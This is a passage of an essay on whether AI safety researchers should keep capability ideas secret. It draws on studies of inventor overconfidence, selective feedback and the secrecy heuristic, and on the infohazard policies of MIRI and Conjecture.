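Independent inventors, who have real money at stake, provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Astebro (2003), in *The Return to Independent Invention*, followed 1,091 inventions and found that only 7 to 9 percent reached the market. Of the 75 that did, 60 percent lost money, so about 30, or just under 3 percent of the total, at least broke even. Six, or about one in 180 of all the inventions, earned returns above 1,400 percent. These proportions are fairly close to the rough estimates for untested machine-learning ideas.

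Many inventors carry on after an expert has told them to stop. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor perseverance after being told to quit*, surveyed inventors who had received such advice, which reliably predicted whether an invention would succeed. After receiving it, 29 percent kept spending money on their project and 51 percent kept spending time on it. The optimists among them spent 166 percent more than the pessimists. Past spending also led to more spending, and someone who had already put in $10,000 typically put in another $10,000.

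In *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, Adomdza studied people who had asked a Canadian agency to evaluate their inventions. These inventors were more overconfident than the general population, but who carried on was explained by optimism and past spending, not by overconfidence in their own judgment. An illusion of control also played a part, and inventors who had spent more time on a project gave less weight to the agency's advice.

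Carrying on isn't always a mistake, though. Because a few very large winners made up for the many losses, the inventions in Astebro's sample returned 11.4 percent on average, more than a safe investment but less than other high-risk ones. Some inventors may have known that their chances were poor and still wanted a small chance of a large win. In *Skewness Seeking*, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2022) report a laboratory experiment in which both students and executives took more risk when a gamble offered such a chance. One explanation they examined is that people give small probabilities too much weight.

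A researcher may be cautious about her own capability idea for two different reasons. She may think it will probably work, which is usually a mistake. Or she may think it has a 3 percent chance of working, and that this is too high when the harm could be great. That judgment about the stakes may be right. But if she gives small probabilities too much weight, she may act as if the chance were 10 or 20 percent.

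The comparison with inventors is also imperfect because an inventor hopes the invention will work, while a safety researcher who fears her idea has some reason to hope it won't. Writing half a page of notes is also a much smaller commitment than spending $10,000. But if she has changed her plans because of the idea, or spent months worrying about it, she has more to lose from finding out that it was worthless.

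### How silence removes correction

These errors would do less damage if authors regularly found out when they were wrong, but an author who keeps her ideas private mostly doesn't. Psychologists call the general problem of learning the outcomes of only some of one's judgments *selective feedback*. An employer, for example, sees how well the people she hired do their jobs, but never how well the people she rejected would have done.

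In *Constructivist Coding*, Elwin, Juslin and colleagues (2007) studied how people learn when they see results only for the options they pick. According to Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, 64 participants looked at four numbers about each of a series of companies, such as staff size, and picked the companies they expected to make a profit. Half of the companies were profitable. One group had 120 practice rounds and saw every result. The other group had 240 rounds but saw results only for the companies they picked. Everyone then made 60 more judgments without seeing results. The first group picked 52 percent of the companies, and the second picked 33 percent.

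Elwin and colleagues explain the gap by proposing that people fill in a missing result with the one they expected, so they remember every company they rejected as unprofitable. The second group therefore remembered too few companies as good and became too choosy.

Selective feedback did not make people worse at the task overall. They picked fewer companies, so they missed more good ones but also avoided more bad ones. The second group also had twice as many practice rounds, so they probably saw about as many results as the first. The experiment supports the claim that people tend to count a missing result as proof that they were right, but not the broader claim that they can't learn from partial results.

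A researcher gets feedback on a capability idea only if she shares it. If she fills in the missing feedback as these participants did, she will remember every idea she withheld as a danger she averted.

The researcher's standards may also drift. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a decision-maker who adjusts a cutoff after every mistake he notices. When he sees all the results, mistakes in both directions move the cutoff back and forth until it settles near the best value. When he assumes that his unseen decisions were all correct, he notices only one kind of mistake, and the cutoff keeps moving in one direction. By analogy, the researcher might notice if an idea she had shared helped an AI company, and she would then become more careful. She would never notice that an idea she had withheld was worthless, so nothing would make her less careful. The drift is probably slow, since the harm from a shared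 idea is hard to notice too. The simulation matched the laboratory figures under many different settings, so it shows that such a drift could happen but doesn't measure its strength.

The effect depends on how common good options are. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, ran a similar experiment in which 20, 50 or 80 percent of the options were good. After 300 rounds, people who saw results only for the options they picked did almost as well as people who saw results for every option. When 20 percent of the options were good, the two groups ended up picking about the same number, though the group with partial results took longer to reach that level. When 50 or 80 percent were good, that group consistently picked too few.

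If we treat sharing an idea as picking an option, and harmless ideas as good options, then capability ideas most resemble the 80 percent case, because most of them are harmless. We would then expect authors to share too few. But the participants had hundreds of rounds, while a safety researcher may have only a few capability ideas a year and wait years to learn anything about them.

Memory makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher has 100 capability ideas over her career, keeps them private and tests none of them, and that 3 of them would work. Other people later have the same 3 ideas, test them and publish, and their papers remind her that she thought of each one first. The other 97 ideas fail whenever anyone tries them, so nobody publishes them, and nothing she reads reminds her of them. When she looks back, she remembers being right 3 times out of 3, although her real record is 3 out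 of 100.

She now wants to estimate the chance that a new idea will work. A standard rule for estimating a chance from a short record is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The record she remembers, 3 successes out of 3, gives 4 out of 5, or 80 percent. Her full record, 3 out of 100, gives 4 out of 102, or about 4 percent. She has reasoned correctly from what she remembers, but her estimate is about twenty times too high. The error is larger still if she counts loose matches as successes, because a vague note about reducing the compute used by early layers could seem to anticipate several later papers.

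She may forget the 97 ideas because people easily overlook what they don't see. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) describes an experiment by Enke in which players had to guess a number from the average of six signals. Each human player had one signal, and five computer players had the others. The experimenter sorted the players into those with high signals and those with low ones, and showed each person only the signals from their own group. Nothing on the screen mentioned the missing signals, and people tended to ignore them. The paper suggests that such neglect is most likely when nothing in the data reminds people that something is missing. A private idea that fails leaves no reminder unless its author kept a list.

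She may overlook that in each of the three successes she remembers, someone else had the idea and published it, so her silence did not keep it from the world. Her silence may have delayed it if she would have published first, and Leake would say that a delay is worth having.

Millidge considers this loss of feedback the main fault of strong secrecy norms. He argues that plausible ideas are easy to think of, that great ideas that actually work are much harder, and that someone who never gets feedback cannot learn to tell the two apart. An outsider could often say within minutes that an idea is old or has an obvious flaw. Millidge adds that people in the alignment community often have neither the wish nor the ability to test such ideas themselves, because rigorous experiments are fiddly and slow to set up. Chan describes the same problem from the author's side, noting that someone who is too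 scared to investigate her own ideas may keep overrating them.

Feedback from other people isn't perfect either. Millidge also says that many ideas that worked extremely well sounded stupid or impractical to almost everyone who first heard them. An author who hears "that won't work" learns something, but less than she would from a test.

### Whether safety researchers have unusually good ideas

An author could accept all this and still believe that her ideas are an exception. Leake argued that if people who care about alignment tend to reason better than others, they are more likely to already have the insights they need, so what they publish will do more for capability researchers than for each other. Chan mentioned another version of the argument, which he does not believe himself: people in deep learning may spend so much time tinkering and so little time thinking that a few careful thinkers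 from outside could have a disproportionate effect.

Chan partly agrees about the talent. He thinks the average alignment researcher is better at machine learning than the average capability researcher, though probably not better than those at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies. Safety researchers might therefore have more good capability ideas per person. But general competence would explain this without any special insight from thinking about alignment, and it should also improve their alignment work. Anyone who argues for silence on these grounds has to claim that competence helps safety researchers come up with capability ideas but doesn't help them make AI safer.

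Competence also improves the odds less than one might think. If a typical outsider's idea has a 3 percent chance of working and a very able researcher's idea has twice that, she can still expect 94 of every 100 ideas to fail. Chan expects even this advantage to vanish at the leading companies, whose staff could do the most with a good idea.

Leake answered a similar objection by saying that it would be better for safety researchers to publish less even if their ideas were only reasonably good, not unusually good. That may be true if one accepts the rest of Leake's argument. But without the claim that their ideas are an exception, researchers have no reason to ignore how often other people's ideas fail.

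Millidge compares safety researchers who believe they have dangerous capability ideas to a party of socialist intellectuals who all claim to have billion-dollar business ideas that they are too principled to carry out. He calls the analogy highly uncharitable. He admits that years of studying capitalism could have taught the intellectuals something about making money, just as years of worrying about dangerous AI could teach someone how to build it, but he would want strong evidence before believing either group's claims.

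A better argument for an exception is based on information rather than talent. Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks in ways most engineers have no reason to, and they sometimes see things others have missed. The designers of H3 credited such work as an inspiration. The researcher's own idea also started from an observation, so it is more likely to work than one based on argument alone. But she has looked at only one small model and has not yet tried replacing a layer.

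## How secrecy makes an idea seem more important

Suppose the researcher with the half page of notes doesn't publish them, but tells some colleagues that she has thought of a way to make training much cheaper and that it is too dangerous to describe. Her colleagues learn nothing about how the idea works, but they may think more highly of her, because she seems to have ideas that matter to the largest AI companies and to be responsible enough to give up the credit. If she had described the idea, one of them might have recognized it from an old paper.

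### A claim nobody can check

Besides the loss of feedback, Beren Millidge objects to strong secrecy norms because of how they affect status. He argues that people who call an idea infohazardous imply that they have powerful ideas and care about safety, and others admire them for both. Because the idea stays secret, nobody can show that it is old or wrong. A false claim therefore carries no penalty, and Millidge expects people to make too many of them. He thinks some sincerely misjudge their ideas, some want the status, and some do both. In the extreme case, he says, the status tempts people to claim a dangerous idea when they have none.

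He compares this to a market without short selling. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can borrow it, sell it and hope to buy it back for less, and such sales push an inflated price down. Nobody can bet against a secret idea in this way, so its perceived importance stays irrationally high.

Skeptical colleagues can still ignore a researcher's claim to have a dangerous idea, and they should when researchers with harmless ideas often make the same claim. Suppose 1,000 researchers each have a capability idea, 10 of the ideas are dangerous, and 8 of the 10 researchers who have them say so. If only 20 of the other 990 also claim to have a dangerous idea, 8 of the 28 claims are true, and listeners should take each one seriously. If 400 of them do, 8 of the 408 claims are true, or about 2 percent. If the 990 make the claim as often as the 10 do, 1 percent of the claims are true, which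 is the chance listeners would have given any of the ideas without hearing a claim.

Millidge thinks organizations make the problem worse. Senior people see more of the secret material, and working on a secret project shows that management trusts you. Leaders can also justify a decision with reasons they say are too dangerous to share, so critics can't dispute them. He concedes that this would be fine if senior people were also the best judges of danger, but in his experience status usually matters more than judgment.

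All this is one person's observation, and nobody seems to have measured how often safety researchers make such claims or whether their colleagues admire them for it. Millidge mocks the claims, which suggests that some listeners already discount them heavily.

### Experiments on secret information

Psychologists have tested one part of this mechanism, the assumption that people think better of information when they believe it is secret. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments about American foreign policy and proposes that people use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, that secrecy is a sign of quality.

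In one experiment, participants made recommendations about foreign political candidates and gave secret information more weight than public information. In a second, participants read two real 1995 government papers, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, that disagreed about whether the United States should stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. The experimenters picked one paper at random and told readers that it had once been classified and that the other had always been public. *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013) reports that readers rated the quality of the information labeled secret 7.46 on average, on a scale from 1 to 11, and the information labeled public 6.93. Because the labels were assigned at random, the papers' content is unlikely to explain the gap.

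The third experiment used a 1978 memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. All participants read the same text and learned that the National Security Council had used it to make decisions, but some believed the memo had been secret and others that it had always been public. Travers and colleagues report in their New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?* that those who thought it had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. They also thought the council's decisions were wiser, although both groups otherwise had the same information about those decisions.

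The second experiment, the only one with published averages, found a modest difference of about half a point on a ten-step scale. Richey gives the p-value as 0.24, but calls the result significant at the 5 percent level and nearly so at the 1 percent level, so she must have meant 0.024. If labels had no effect, a gap this large would turn up by luck about once in forty tries. She also reports that people with a higher opinion of the information had a higher opinion of the decision. The correlation was 0.41 with a p-value of 0.003, which implies a sample of only about 50 people, so the experiments are small.

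There seems to be no direct replication. Two related foreign policy studies differ on how the public responds to secrecy. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to argue that when unnamed officials reveal selected secrets, the public infers that a military action is succeeding and supports it more. But in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, people generally disliked secret negotiations. They minded less when the talks involved sensitive information, and more when the government was trying to avoid criticism at home. If this carries over to research, the status that Millidge describes depends on colleagues believing the researcher's reason for secrecy. A researcher who claims to have a secret result whenever someone criticizes her work may lose status.

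Dick Heuer, commenting on Richey's post, doubted that the preference is a mistake. He asked what evidence there was that a classified report on an event is less accurate than a newspaper story about it. Kristan Wheaton answered that the participants had rated the same information differently because of its label. Both have a point. The experimenters had assigned the labels at random, so the labels gave no information about the text. But the participants didn't know that, and outside the laboratory a secret document may well be better than a public one. Another commenter added that the rule of thumb that secret information is better stops working when officials stamp "secret" on too many documents. Millidge fears the same thing has happened to "infohazard".

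People who handle secrets for a living may also prefer secret information. The National Intelligence University (2021) describes a strong preference for classified over open sources in American intelligence agencies, sometimes at the expense of accuracy. This is a judgment about the agencies' culture, not an experimental finding.

None of these experiments shows that a researcher overrates her own idea because she keeps it secret. The participants judged other people's documents, which a government had kept secret, presumably for good reason, whereas the researcher knows that she chose to keep her idea secret. The participants could also read the documents, but her colleagues hear only that she has an idea. The effect on them may be larger, because they have nothing else to judge by, or smaller, because they may suspect that she is exaggerating.

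The closest evidence about secret-keepers comes from *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024), which studied people who keep secrets for their employers, with 12,211 participants across its studies. Keeping such secrets made people feel higher in status and find more meaning in their work, but also feel more isolated and stressed. The researchers attribute the feeling of status to the employer's trust, and they expected that secrets kept for a friend or family would not produce it. By that reasoning, a researcher who alone knows about her idea should feel little of this status, while a member of a small circle that guards ideas together should feel much more. The studies measured how people felt about themselves and their jobs, not whether they overrated the secrets.

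### One institute's experience

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, is the best-documented case of a safety group that kept its research secret by default. In November 2018, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced in *2018 update* that most of its results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific safety benefit.

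He worried that nobody could tell where an insight would lead in five or ten years, and this had little to do with how powerful the results already were. He described the work as "deconfusion", or clearing up basic concepts such as optimization until people can think about them without talking nonsense, and he wrote that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. An insight might turn out to be like interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't speed up computers, or like probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph but guided the people who built programs that can. MIRI therefore treated many insights as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

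If a group starts from that presumption, its secrecy about a result is almost no evidence of the result's quality, but outsiders can easily miss this. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called MIRI's policy "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet" to the question of how openly to discuss dangerous research. Readers could reasonably conclude that MIRI had found something remarkable.

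Soares also argued that secrecy helped people think. Researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't worked out, and they reported thinking more freely when everyone in the room knew that nothing would leave it. Even if a fear turned out to be silly, he wrote, it was better to have to examine it before publishing the idea than before mentioning it to a colleague. This is a serious argument against Millidge, because on this account the policy increased criticism among insiders while it reduced criticism from outside. Soares acknowledged the loss of outside criticism, and expected to face most of the policy's drawbacks in full, including less feedback and more difficulty raising money.

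MIRI had already spent a lot of effort checking for a danger that did not materialize. Its researchers had developed logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, recalled in the same post that the group "tried paranoidly" to make sure the theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. According to a later forum comment, the delay lasted almost six months. Soares reported that by 2018 machine-learning researchers were not using the theory.

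In 2018 Soares wrote that none of the researchers expected the secret research to die soon, and that some hoped it would eventually open a way into all the basic alignment problems. But in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He did not know whether it failed because of how they had carried it out, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory.

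Secrecy isn't necessarily to blame for the disappointment, since ambitious research also fails in the open, and MIRI's staff gave up on their own project after about three years and announced it. The case shows that a group can keep its work secret for years, accept real drawbacks to do so, and then find that the work doesn't serve its purpose. It doesn't settle whether some part of that work would have helped other people build more capable systems.

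### Working under the rules

Jessica Taylor, who was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, describes the atmosphere before the announcement in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR is the Center for Applied Rationality, a closely connected organization that ran workshops on reasoning.) She writes that many colleagues moved to secret projects during that time, and that she learned almost nothing about those projects. MIRI told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, because someone on a secret project might then have to reveal that it existed. They were to talk instead to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

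The caution extended beyond inventions. When Taylor wanted to write a blog post estimating when AI would reach human level, others discouraged her, arguing that an honest public conversation about the question would bring human-level AI sooner. She later published similar forecasts and invites readers to judge how dangerous they are.

Taylor also describes "rarity narratives", a term she borrows from Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, another group in the same region. In these stories, a group is so unusual that the future depends on it. Taylor links them to MIRI's plans for saving the world rather than to its secrecy, though secrecy makes them harder to check. People around MIRI said that it might solve its part of the problem faster than the rest of the world could build human-level AI, partly because its researchers were "actually trying" and others weren't. Taylor thinks such stories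 make a group inward-looking and less willing to learn from outsiders. She doesn't reject them altogether, because some groups do matter a great deal, and she holds a similar view of her own work. She objects to groups that claim to be special but are not honest and careful with information.

Taylor had a severe mental health crisis in October 2017. She suggests that a year of being told a blog post could help destroy the world made it easier for her to believe she could destroy it herself. Others in the discussion blamed different influences, and one person's illness can't show how the rules affected people in general. Her description of the rules is better supported. Soares replied that she was truthfully reporting what she remembered, though he felt she had misunderstood him on several points. The example he discussed at length was about a plan for making the future safe, not secrecy.

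Several people in the thread defended the rule against asking. One pointed out that such rules are normal in military and intelligence work, where employees may not even admit that certain projects exist. Another said that even trustworthy people occasionally let something slip, so an organization limits the damage by telling each of them only what they need to know. Conjecture's arithmetic about thirty people sharing a secret supports this. A third possible reason is that a group has to set up its rules before it has anything worth hiding, because afterwards it is too late. If that was the motive, the rules were not evidence of what MIRI had already found. But they could easily give a new employee the impression that colleagues in the next office had found something extraordinary.

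Taylor was not persuaded, and answered that the rule hid only who was working on a secret project, which nobody could use to reconstruct an idea. Letting people say that they had a secret project, without saying which one, would have protected the ideas just as well. She suspected that the rule served to isolate people from one another. Her argument about protecting ideas is strong, but the motive is a guess, and a clumsy rule copied from government practice would look the same to the people following it. Another participant thought that some researchers might prefer a blanket rule because they would not have to work out what they may say each time, but Taylor replied that nobody had given them the choice.

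A critic of the rule also objected on research grounds, writing that if MIRI wanted careful people to stay ahead of careless ones, the careful ones needed to be able to talk to each other without going through a manager. This is similar to an older argument about secret technology.

### Why secret projects may decide badly

In *The Weapon of Openness*, a 1989 essay about military technology, the American physicist and engineer Arthur Kantrowitz argued that a secret project can't ask most outside experts to suggest ideas, look for flaws, or help when insiders disagree. He thought that insiders therefore settle technical disputes by political strength, and choose whatever flatters or protects the people in charge. A project that only improves an existing machine may survive this, but one that attempts a large leap will make false starts and needs people who are free to point them out.

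He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for prestige, politics or money. In open science, opponents attack a cherished error at conferences and in journals, but inside a secret project they have to do so in front of the people who cherish it. The belief that the project's secrets are valuable is an obvious candidate for a cherished error, because the leaders' standing and the staff's sacrifices both depend on it. MIRI's admission in 2020 is a counterexample, since its leaders publicly gave up a project they had inspired.

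The Manhattan Project looks like a larger counterexample, but Kantrowitz argued that scientists who move into secret work in an emergency bring the habits of open science with them. At first they get the advantages of secrecy without most of the disadvantages, but those habits later decay. If he was right, a group can't infer from its early successes that its secrecy is harmless.

Kantrowitz offered few examples and little evidence. A critic in a later online discussion of the essay agreed that secrecy does harm but saw no sign that the harm keeps growing. Defense contractors and the US National Security Agency have worked in secret for decades without obvious decline, and the agency probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Private companies also develop products in secret, often well.

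Secrecy cuts a group off from outside critics, but some groups can still test their ideas and get a clear result. A company that trains a model with a secret method soon finds out whether the model is better, and a codebreaking agency finds out whether it can read the messages. A researcher who keeps an idea in her notes has neither critics nor a test. MIRI was somewhere in between. It wrote software to try out its intuitions, but Soares conceded that for the time being the case for its progress rested mostly on abstract arguments.

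### What the status argument leaves open

Millidge's argument fits people who announce that they have a secret. Someone who never mentions her idea gains no admiration, and she gives up a paper that might have helped her career. If she works where publishing is the normal way to succeed, she has an incentive to publish. A defender of MIRI's policy made this point about machine learning in general, where few people regard the risk of harm as a real reason not to publish. He expected many researchers to decide too quickly that their work was "obviously safe", and said the policy was meant to remove the pressure to decide early. The incentive Millidge describes exists mainly in a small community that honors caution, and nearly everywhere else researchers have an incentive to publish.

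Keeping secrets is also unpleasant. Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019) found that secrecy tires people by making them feel isolated and conflicting with their wish to connect with others, and that this fatigue affects their persistence and performance on tasks. MIRI expected to lose recruits and donations because of its secrecy, and Soares wrote that most people in the field already looked at its researchers "kind of funny" when they got excited about work like logical induction. People who put up with this for years are probably sincere, which makes vanity a poor explanation for their silence, though sincerity doesn't mean they judge the danger of their ideas accurately.

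Listeners can weaken the incentive without making anyone reveal anything. A participant in another discussion of MIRI suggested basing any credit for its leaders' undisclosed ideas only on their public writing and on what one learns from trusted people who have worked closely with them. If everyone followed this rule, people would gain no credit by announcing that they had a secret.

Even if a researcher enjoys feeling important, her idea is no less likely to work. If all 1,000 imaginary researchers are equally likely to claim to have a dangerous idea, 1 percent of the claims are true, so a claim is useless as evidence. But 10 of the researchers still have dangerous ideas, and they may be as vain as the rest. Millidge makes an exception for such cases, saying that someone who has really found a new technique that makes training a hundred times faster should, in general, not share it.

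## Asking experienced practitioners

A researcher who has kept an idea secret can first discuss it privately with one person, ideally a practitioner with long hands-on experience of training AI models and seeing ideas fail. Within minutes, a practitioner can often tell her whether the idea is old, whether people have tried it, and why similar ideas usually fail. If nobody has tried it, even a very good practitioner can mostly only guess whether it will work.

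### What one conversation can settle

If she describes her idea for early layers that use less compute to an engineer who has trained several large language models, he may recognize it from a paper that her search missed because the paper uses a different name. Or he may remember that two colleagues tried it a few years ago, got a model that used slightly less compute but was noticeably worse, and moved on without writing anything down, so no literature search would have found their attempt.

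The engineer may also ask whether the savings would shrink in a larger model, even if he doesn't know the answer. Each layer of a transformer needs roughly the same amount of computation. If her small model has eight layers and three of them do the same simple thing, replacing those three could save up to three eighths of the computation. But a large model might have 80 layers. If only three of those behaved this way, she would save less than 4 percent, even if the replacement needed no computation.

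Experienced practitioners know something about whether an idea is new, how much difference it would make, and whether anyone would act on it, because they have seen what engineers are working on and what they have abandoned.

If an experienced practitioner says he has never heard of the idea, the value of that answer depends on where he works. A university researcher may not know that three companies adopted it last year, and an employee of one of those companies may not be free to say so.

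### When nobody has tried the idea

Practitioners are much worse at judging ideas whose results they haven't seen. In the test by Wen, Si and colleagues, language researchers did no better than chance, even though they had 18.6 papers each on average. They agreed with their group's majority about as often as reviewers for the NeurIPS conference agreed on which papers to accept in 2021, so two practitioners who give the researcher the same verdict may just have similar tastes.

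Experts seem to know which of their predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) set 405 tasks based on recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and human experts predicted only about 20 percent of the results correctly. The study by Wen, Si and colleagues offered only two possible answers, so its results can be compared with a coin toss, but this figure cannot. The experts' accuracy was about 5 percent when they thought a result could not be predicted without running the experiment, and about 80 percent when they thought it could. The AI models in the same test scored between 14 and 26 percent and could not tell in this way which of their predictions were reliable.

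If the pattern holds in machine learning, the researcher should ask the engineer how predictable the result is before asking what he expects. An answer like "It makes training unstable, and I can tell you why" deserves far more weight than "I doubt it."

Beren Millidge has remarked that many very successful ideas first sounded stupid or impractical to almost everyone. If an idea sounds good to practitioners, someone has probably tried it already, so an important idea that is still untried may well be one they would dismiss. An engineer who dismisses a researcher's idea only because it sounds odd therefore gives her little evidence about whether it works. His reaction does give her some evidence about whether anyone would act on it, because most other engineers who read it on a forum would probably react as he did.

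### Whom to ask first

A researcher can sensibly start with a literature search, because it takes a few hours and reveals almost nothing about her idea to other people. Next comes a trusted colleague, who need not know anything about large models but can catch a plain mistake, help her state the idea in two sentences and suggest who would know more. Someone who has trained large models comes last, because such people are scarce and more of them work near the companies that could use the idea. If the search settles the question for half her ideas and the colleague settles it for half the rest, she has to take only one in four to the practitioner.

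She can also ask about the problem without revealing her solution. If she asks, "Has anyone tried to make the early layers use less compute, and what went wrong?", she may hear the whole history of such attempts. A question draws some attention to its subject, but every company that trains large models already wants layers that use less compute, so an engineer would learn very little from this one.

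The order fails if the colleague and the practitioner can only say whether the idea sounds exciting, so the researcher should ask each of them for something she can check, such as the name of a paper, a result they remember or a reason for failure.

### Conjecture's written procedure

A researcher working alone has to find her own advisers. An organization can appoint them in advance, and Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is the fullest published account of how one did so. The company adopted it a few months after starting work. It covered only information that could make AI more capable, and put every project at one of three levels:

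- *Secret* information could go only to people named on a written list.
- *Private* information could go to members of a named group, such as the company's staff or another alignment organization.
- *Public* information could go to anyone, although the company still asked staff to use discretion.

Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the "appointed infohazard coordinator" and had access to every secret and private project. Three colleagues were listed, in order, as his successors. When a project began, he and its leader discussed what it covered, what form the information already existed in, who knew about it and who should know.

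Anyone could ask to start a project as secret, and Leahy had to accept unless he could show why it shouldn't be. Any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" was to start as secret. Making a project less secret was much harder. To move it from secret to private, every member and the coordinator had to agree. To move it from private to public, every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree. The company was still recruiting those outsiders, and gave the well-known alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as examples of people it had in mind.

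The policy also includes a similar case, in which an employee on a public project thinks of some experiments, worries that they might improve capabilities and wonders whether to tell anyone. Conjecture suggested that he talk privately to the project leader or the coordinator and assume there was a risk until they knew more. They could then start a secret side project to find out how dangerous the idea was, and make it public if it proved safe. In a second version, the employee thinks a capability gain is very unlikely and the idea would help alignment, so he could discuss it without treating it as secret, because "ultimately, a policy should be practical".

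This is better than silence, since the employee gets a second opinion and perhaps an experiment. But Conjecture specified who should judge an idea and said little about how. One reader complained that the document described a process but, apart from five examples, did not help anyone decide whether a given idea was dangerous. Conjecture had promised to write better guidelines after trying the policy for some months. *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), the version on Conjecture's website, omits that promise and the names of the possible outside advisers.

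Conjecture was strict about secrecy because it thought that trust does not scale. In its example, 30 people share secrets. If each person is 99 percent reliable, there is a 74 percent chance that all of them keep quiet. That chance drops to 21 percent if each is 95 percent reliable, and to 4 percent if each is 90 percent reliable. Each person would have to be about 99.8 percent reliable for a 95 percent chance that nothing gets out.

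The calculation assumes that people leak independently of each other and that every leak is equally bad, even one to a friend who soon forgets it. It is a good argument against telling a whole company but a weak one against telling one adviser. Suppose the engineer has a 95 percent chance of keeping the researcher's secret and her idea has a 3 percent chance of working. The chance that it both works and leaks through him is 5 percent of 3 percent, or about 1 in 670. With three such advisers, it is about 1 in 230. Conjecture would answer that some leaks are far worse than others and that people usually can't tell in advance which ones, so even 1 in 670 may be too much for a very harmful idea.

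Strict confidentiality rules can also make practitioners useless as advisers. In one of Conjecture's scenarios, an employee at an informal gathering hears somebody describe an idea close to one of the company's secret projects. He is not allowed to discuss it, but he is allowed to find out how far the other person has got. The company counted even its use of published methods as sensitive, so if the researcher had asked an employee whether anybody already used her idea, he might have had to keep quiet because the answer was yes. Larger companies have commercial reasons for similar rules.

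### What became of the policy

Eight months after Conjecture started, its leaders reported that the policy bound all employees and that many people had praised it (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022, in *Conjecture*). No other organization had publicly committed to a similar policy, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. Anthropic has said that it weighs each release case by case and has a formal review procedure for difficult ones, but it does not seem to have published that procedure in comparable detail.

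In the same retrospective, Conjecture announced that it would publish the rest of its research faster and in rougher form. Leahy and colleagues thought they had spent too long polishing their work, partly out of fear of embarrassment, and they wanted outside criticism sooner. Dangerous information would stay restricted. This is a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the ideas they thought most powerful would get the least criticism.

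In *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, two anonymous critics later called the company's policy a fairly standard way of dividing up research, like the rules at hedge funds and on classified projects, and thought it might have been good to adopt. But they objected that it let only the chief executive see everything. Staff might not know that some projects existed, so they could not judge the company's strategy or tell whether the company was adding to the risk from AI.

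By then Conjecture was trying to build AI systems that reason the way people do, and it withheld details of the plan under the policy. The critics said this made the project hard to evaluate. They wanted Conjecture to publish more technical detail or, if there were specific dangers, to show the plan to a few trusted outside researchers. Conjecture's own rules required a similar review before publication. Authors need outside review most when their work will stay secret, and the critics wanted it in that case.

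The critics also pointed out that although employees signed nondisclosure agreements, nothing obliged the leaders to keep the policy. Leahy had earlier helped found EleutherAI, which did its research in the open. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down. The company does not seem to have published how many projects it made secret, how many it later released, or whether any would have helped other developers. One reader had asked in 2022 for a report after six months, but noted that Conjecture might find it hard to write one without leaking something.

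### Asking an AI model

An AI model is always available, won't spread the idea among colleagues, and was trained on far more papers than any practitioner has read. It is probably most useful for finding out whether an idea is old. With a search tool, it can look for the researcher's method under names she would never have thought of. If it finds a match, she can check the paper. If it finds nothing, she has learned no more than from her own empty search, since neither covers unpublished failures.

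A model's judgment also depends on how much it reads of the papers it finds. When Wen, Si and colleagues added a search tool to GPT-4.1 and gave it only the abstracts of the papers it found, its accuracy at picking the better of two ideas fell from 42 to 39 percent, and it leaned toward older ideas. With summaries of the whole papers, its accuracy rose to 53 percent. Scores can fall below 50 percent because the researchers asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite order, and counted the model as wrong if it changed its answer.

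Models are also getting better at predicting whether an idea will work when they are trained on the outcomes of earlier ideas. On the same 45 pairs that the human experts judged, the system Wen, Si and colleagues trained this way got 29 right, while the experts' majority vote got 22. Luck may explain some of that seven-pair gap. The system did about as well, 63.6 percent, on unpublished research projects, whose results it could not have seen.

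Without special training, the models of 2025 did no better than chance, but Claude Opus 5.5, also without it, correctly predicted the direction of 82 percent of changes in the small contest programs that Bansal and colleagues used. Suppose that 11 percent of the ideas the researcher finds convincing would work. If a model judged them with the same accuracy and its mistakes were unrelated to hers, a favorable forecast would raise an idea's chance of working to about 36 percent, and an unfavorable one would lower it to under 3 percent. Either forecast would be useful, though not conclusive.

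Her own results would probably be worse. The model would be reading her notes, so an argument that misled her might also mislead the model. The strongest models predicted less accurately when they saw only a description of the idea without the code, and she has no code. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions explained 94 percent of the variation in results on a program that spots abusive comments, but only 39 percent on one that identifies dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81 percent down to 2 percent. She can't know beforehand whether her problem is one that models predict well. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such forecasts can help decide which experiments to run first but can't replace the experiments.

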